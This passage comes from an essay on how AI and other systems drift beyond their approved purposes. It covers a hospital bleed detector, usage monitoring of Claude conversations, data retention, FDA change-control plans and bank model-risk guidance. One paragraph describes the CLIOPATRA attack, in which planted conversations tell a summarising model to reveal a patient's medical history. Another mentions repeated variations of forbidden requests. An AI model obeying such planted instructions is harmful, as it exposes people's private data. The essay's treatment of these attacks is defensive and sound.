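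OpenAI's reason is partly persuasive, since a ban on all military use would cover even an army's payroll. But the company could have permitted cyber defence by name and kept the rest of the ban. Google's reason is broader, because it would support relaxing almost any limit as long as a rival had fewer. Neither company pointed to test results showing that its models had become safe enough for uses it had forbidden. OpenAI's later exclusions show that a company can also add limits, although these are narrower than the ban it dropped.

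### The case for unforeseen uses

Many technologies have good uses that their makers never planned. Pfizer researchers were testing sildenafil for chest pain when they noticed that it caused erections, which led the company to sell it as Viagra. Doctors now also prescribe it for high blood pressure in the lungs. Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web to help physicists at CERN keep track of documents. Restricting either invention to its original purpose would have left many people worse off.

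*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) estimated that 21% of American prescriptions for 160 common drugs in 2001 were for uses the regulator had not approved. This supports arguments both against and for restricting secondary uses, since doctors plainly find unapproved uses valuable, but 73% of those prescriptions had little or no scientific support.

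New uses of AI can expose harm, too. Kornweitz describes a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that scored patients' health risks. The algorithm had no information on race and used the cost of past care as a stand-in for need. The researchers combined its scores with data on race, which nobody had built it for, and showed that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients because the health system had spent less on Black patients.

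A ban on new uses therefore harms people too, though they are harder to identify than the people harmed by a bad extension. For example, nobody can name the patient whom an unapproved use would have saved. Even a temporary block can do harm. Kornweitz objects to a proposal that police software should pause for human review whenever a new use might conflict with its purpose, because people may be waiting for the system to process their documents. The disease researchers whose questions Claude refused are a real but minor example of the same harm.

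### Evidence that separates creep from justified extension

In 2020 doctors turned to two old drugs to treat Covid-19. The British RECOVERY trial assigned hospital patients to treatments at random. Among patients on ventilators, 29% of those given the steroid dexamethasone died within 28 days, against 41% of those who received usual care. Among patients who needed no oxygen, dexamethasone showed no benefit and may have done harm. Hydroxychloroquine, which the FDA had authorised for emergency use in March 2020, did not reduce deaths in the same trial, and the agency withdrew its authorisation in June. Both new uses had seemed plausible, but testing justified only the use of dexamethasone, and only for some patients.

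Dated records and test results both matter, and one can be favorable when the other is not. The records show whether someone knowingly decided on the new use before it began, and the test results show whether the system does the new job well enough for the people it will affect.

| New use | Did an open decision come first? | Evidence for the new use |
|---|---|---|
| Dexamethasone for Covid-19 | Yes | Randomised trial: benefit for patients on oxygen or ventilators |
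| Hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 | Yes, as an emergency measure | Weak at first; the trial then found no benefit |
| Police use of TraceTogether | No, parliament voted afterwards | One murder investigation |
| COMPAS in sentencing | No, the state's highest court ruled afterwards | No validation on Wisconsin's population by 2016 |
| Claude for the two excluded military uses | No such use known; both sides argued in public | No public test supports it; Anthropic considers the model unfit |

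Police use of TraceTogether and the use of COMPAS in sentencing look like creep by Koops's definition, at least before parliament and the court stepped in. The use of hydroxychloroquine does not, although it was a mistake. How openly a new use was adopted does not determine whether it turns out well. To defend a new use of its detector, a hospital needs a record of the decision and results from the new group of patients, and it should compare those results with the original approval.

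### How common expansion is

These cases can't show that expansion is usual, because people write about systems whose uses grew and caused trouble. Suppose that only 5% of systems expand beyond their purpose, and that people write about 60% of those but only 1% of the rest. Of every 1,000 systems, the literature would then cover 30 that expanded and about 10 that didn't. About three-quarters of published cases would involve expansion, even though 95% of systems did not expand.

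Secondary uses do not always expand, though the counterexamples get less attention. Australia introduced a contact-tracing app in April 2020, and within three weeks its parliament passed a law barring police from using the data for ordinary investigations. Many other countries built apps on a design by Apple and Google in which phones exchanged random codes and no central database recorded who had met whom, so there was much less data for police to request.

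To measure how common expansion is, researchers would need to list systems at the time of approval, record each one's purpose, and check all of them after, say, three years. They would also have to decide in advance what counts as expansion. If one employee using an assistant to plan a holiday is enough, nearly every general-purpose assistant will have expanded within a week. Kornweitz's claim that creep is the normal condition of any algorithmic system would need such a count to support it, but his essay offers only examples.

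The three main cases are better evidence about causes, though they don't support all six equally. They document cheap reuse, emergencies, users' initiative and pressure from customers. None clearly documents a series of small steps in which each reviewer considered only the most recent one. The 63% in the compounding example is calculated correctly, and the process it describes may be common, but an investigator would need the record of each approval to show that it happened in a particular system.

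## Detecting new uses and deciding whether to allow them

To find out whether people are using its bleed detector for new purposes, a hospital needs to compare actual use with the use it approved. This is done through *change control*. Staff record the approved purpose, measure how people use the software and investigate any differences. They then check the new use against the original approval and approve, restrict or withdraw it.

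### A baseline that staff can check

"Flagging urgent brain scans" is too vague to serve as a record, because almost any use of the detector would fit it. A better record gives each part of the approval a value that someone can look up later, and a signal that triggers a review. The figures in this example are invented:

| | Approved baseline | Signal for a review |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Emergency patients aged 22 and over | Any scan from another queue or a younger patient |
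| Output | A flag and a place in the queue | Any text the software adds to a patient's record |
| Accuracy | 65% of alerts correct | Below 55% in any month |
| Human check | A radiologist reads every scan | A patient goes home before a radiologist has opened the scan |

Software can count scans by queue and age without anyone reading a patient's notes. The check in the last row would catch a ward doctor who treats a missing alert as an all-clear. The detector's logs don't record what the doctor did, but the hospital can compare when the patient left with when a radiologist opened the scan.

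The threshold for the accuracy signal has to allow for chance. If a detector is right 65% of the time and produces 100 alerts a month, its measured accuracy will fall below 55% in roughly one month in 70. If its true accuracy dropped to 50%, a 55% threshold would trigger the signal in about four months out of five. A 64% threshold would trigger it in more than a third of months when accuracy hadn't changed, and staff would soon ignore it.

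### Counting uses without reading conversations

A chat assistant is harder to measure than a detector, because its uses are buried in text that may be private. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic approached this problem with its own users. Clio works in four steps:

1. A model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done.
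2. Software converts the answers to one question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones.
3. Another model reads examples from each group and writes a title and a short description.
4. Software arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from broad categories down to specific tasks.

Analysts see the descriptions and the size of each group, but not the conversations. Clio prompts the models to leave out private details, drops groups with too few people or conversations, and uses a model to remove any description that still contains private information.

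To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also audited 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so the hospital assistant's vendor could afford something similar every month.

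The method can find uses that nobody thought to look for. Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together the conversations revealed a coordinated scheme, and Anthropic removed the accounts. For safety work like this, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and lets a few staff trace results to individual accounts.

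Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026 it let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the tool is sensitive to how questions are worded, and that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The teams tested their questions on a public dataset, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

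Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) advises against using open-ended groups to estimate how common a behaviour is. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and a conversation about several topics goes into only one. If a question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will name one even where there is none. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring frequency. The hospital assistant's vendor could ask whether each request concerns installation, the meaning of an alert, a fault, an opinion on a scan or none of these. It could then use open-ended groups to find out what the "none of these" requests are about.

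The pilot also left out business customers and developers who build products on Claude, so a hospital can't rely on such studies to learn how its own staff use an assistant.

Descriptions of groups may also leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio with artificial medical conversations. The attacker knew a target's age, sex and one symptom, and planted enough similar conversations to form a group around the target's conversation. The planted text also told the summarising model to reveal the target's details. The attack recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and its answers were almost always right. Anthropic considers the attack impractical on the live system, because the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling from a huge volume of traffic. Auditors from Imperial College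 London could not identify any users from the published results. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the protection depends on how many conversations an attacker can plant. A hospital assistant would have far less traffic to hide a patient in, so its vendor should keep even the summaries confidential.

### What a clean sample can miss

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent and isn't suited to finding rare ones. Reading a random sample has a similar limit, but one that the vendor can calculate. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 random requests to the hospital assistant and find none out of scope. If the true share of out-of-scope requests is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^1000. The usual upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

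(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

The true share may therefore still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 requests per million. Dividing 3 by the number of requests read gives an approximation of this share.

| Requests read, none out of scope | Upper limit | Out-of-scope requests per million | Reading time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 2.5 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 8 hours |
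| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 83 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 250 hours |

This assumes that reviewers recognise every out-of-scope request. If they notice only 80% of them, the limit for 1,000 requests rises to nearly 0.4%. The sample must also cover all the times and places where people use the assistant, because a sample of daytime requests would miss a night shift that has started to ask for diagnoses.

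Finding rare uses by having people read more requests is expensive. The vendor could instead run a classifier on every request and have people read the ones it flags, plus a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, nobody would know what the classifier had missed.

### Zero data retention

All these methods require someone to keep the requests, or at least process them in bulk. But many banks, law firms and hospitals want *zero data retention*, in which the AI company discards each prompt and answer after processing them.

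The conflict became acute in June 2026, when Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention for its Mythos-class models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request until one works. A system that checks each request separately and then deletes it can't detect the pattern. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), customers in regulated industries accepted the argument but often couldn't use the models, because they would have had to notify their own clients, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material.

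Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced in September and released as a public beta in November, is meant to satisfy both sides. The customer keeps prompts and responses for 30 days in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems scan them for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to build cyberweapons, stolen passwords, or agents that break into systems when their users didn't intend it. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), the customer's security team then receives a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the related data.

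So the customer investigates its own staff. That makes sense for patient records, which hospital employees already have permission to see. It works less well if the customer is careless or is itself misusing the model, because Anthropic can't read the conversation to check. The customer also has to pay people to handle the alerts.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards does not monitor for every use outside a system's purpose. For example, a nurse who asked the hospital assistant for a diagnosis would not trigger a warning about cyberweapons. But the hospital would now hold a month of its own logs and could run a topic classifier on them to find such requests.

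If the assistant's vendor can't keep any text, it could label each request "in scope" or "out of scope", then delete the text and keep the label. Anthropic similarly stores the results of its safety classifiers even under its zero-retention agreements. The vendor could then track out-of-scope use over time, but it couldn't go back to check whether the labels were right.

Monitoring by AI companies may become harder still. Metz reports that OpenAI is testing "private inference", which would hide prompts from the company even while its models process them. The customer would then have to do most of the monitoring.

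### A proposal to draft reports

Suppose the hospital's monitoring shows radiologists pasting findings into a public chatbot, and the detector's vendor offers to add report drafting. The hospital should compare report drafting with the use it originally approved, flagging scans, even if it has approved other extensions since.

The proposal would change almost every row of the baseline. The software would write text in patients' records, and radiologists would edit its drafts, so the evidence on triage supports very little of the proposal.

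The hospital could collect new evidence in two stages. The first is a *silent trial*, in which the software drafts reports that no radiologist sees, and researchers compare them with the radiologists' reports. If the drafts missed no bleeds in 300 scans that had them, the true miss rate could still be 1%, by the same arithmetic as before. If 10% of emergency scans show bleeds, the hospital would need about 3,000 scans to find those 300.

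A silent trial can't show how drafts affect the people who read them. To test that, radiologists would read old scans with and without drafts, and some of the drafts would be deliberately wrong. The hospital would also measure whether drafting slowed the detector.

The hospital could then approve drafting if the results were good and the vendor had the necessary clearance. It could also restrict drafting, for example by showing the draft only after the radiologist has recorded whether there is a bleed. This would save less time but keep the radiologist's judgement independent on the most important finding. If the hospital rejected the proposal, it should also block the chatbot and find another way to reduce the typing. Before any trial, the sensible decision is to allow only the silent stage.

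### Changes that a manufacturer can plan in advance

The vendor couldn't add drafting on its own authority either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time, expecting it to stay largely the same, and generally requires another submission when the device needs to change. This approach suits devices that rarely change, such as scalpels, better than software that its maker wants to retrain every few months.

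A *predetermined change control plan* lets the maker get approval for changes in advance. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then introduce each listed change without a new submission if it follows the plan and the change passes the tests.

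For the bleed detector, the limits would look roughly like this:

| Change | Can a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retrain on more scans to reduce false alarms | Yes, with a test and a minimum result |
| Accept images from another make of scanner | Yes, on the same terms |
| Include patients aged 18 to 21 | Perhaps, since the FDA accepts only limited changes of this kind |
| Draft reports | No |

Drafting falls outside what the plan can cover because it is a new intended use. Most such devices reach the market because the FDA finds them *substantially equivalent* to an earlier device, and that finding requires the same intended use. A plan that changed the use would remove the basis for the clearance. The plan's tests would also be wrong for drafting, since a target for correct flags doesn't measure the quality of a paragraph.

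The law on these plans also prevents a series of small changes from shifting the standard. A company that seeks clearance by comparing its product with an earlier device must use the version the FDA cleared, before any changes were made under that device's plan.

Few manufacturers use the plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues studied devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most makers of AI devices did not have one, which they called a "missed opportunity", according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. IntuitionLabs, a software company, cites a count by the consultancy Innolitics that found plans in 10.2% of new AI clearances in 2025. The share among all AI devices on the market is probably lower, because most were authorised before the FDA had finished its guidance. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* gives a total of 1,430 authorisations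 by December 2025.

Some of the other makers leave the software alone, some file new submissions, and some decide that a change is too small to need one. The figures don't show how many do each, so a low share doesn't mean that these makers change their devices without review.

### Model risk in banks

American banks have had written procedures for this problem since 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued the SR 11-7 guidance. The agencies warned that even a sound model could be risky if a bank misapplied it, and told banks to review each model at least once a year.

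On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. The new guidance still covers model use, validation, monitoring and governance, but encourages each bank to fit its controls to its own risks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

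The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as new and rapidly evolving. Its principles would be relevant to a bank that applied a car-loan model to mortgages, but not to one whose staff began using a chat assistant to assess mortgage applications, even though a general-purpose assistant is much easier to put to new uses. The agencies had a reason to wait, since rules written for statistical models might not suit language models, and they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. Until they address these systems, a bank can still voluntarily follow the same practices by listing its models, recording what each is for, and retesting a model when its use changes.

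### Expiry dates and forced renewal

Monitoring is of little use if nobody acts on it. An expiry date forces a decision, because the permission ends unless someone renews it.

Mark Loeb and colleagues tested a simple expiry rule in a trial of 692 patients with urinary catheters at three Canadian hospitals, published in 2008. For half the patients, a prewritten order told staff to remove the catheter unless the patient met listed criteria. Those patients had about 1.7 fewer days of unnecessary catheter use on average. The trial did not show that the order reduced infections; the rates were 19.0% with it and 20.2% without.

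Renewal can also become routine. In 2001 the US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It kept an expiry date on Section 215, which let investigators demand business records, and extended it once in 2010 and twice in 2011. During this time, intelligence agencies were using Section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The public and many legislators did not know this until Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. When the provision next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection.

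The power always had a deadline, but the deadline led to a real decision only after legislators and voters learned how agencies were using the power. A hospital that renews a permission without looking at the usage figures would be extending it without a real decision, as happened in the earlier extensions.

Frequent renewal also has drawbacks. Staff who repeat a full validation of a simple model that hasn't changed have less time to validate models that have changed. In 2025, the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require small community banks to validate their models every year.

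Alternatively, a developer can review a permission when something changes. Help Net Security reported that when Anthropic expanded its programme for verified cyber defenders in October, the company planned to evaluate existing members automatically for access to newer models and leave their settings for older models in place. This avoids needless paperwork, but members whose work changes while they use the same model might not face another check.

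For the drafting trial, the hospital could combine the two methods. Permission would end after 90 days, and any update to the model would trigger an earlier review. To renew permission, the head of radiology would need the current usage figures, the errors found so far and a comparison with the original approval. The detector's own permissions would not expire.

The hospital could also test its reviewers. Reviewers who have renewed 40 permissions in a row may be approving everything, or all 40 may have deserved renewal. To find out, an auditor could submit a request with an obvious fault, such as usage figures from the wrong department, and see whether anyone sends it back.
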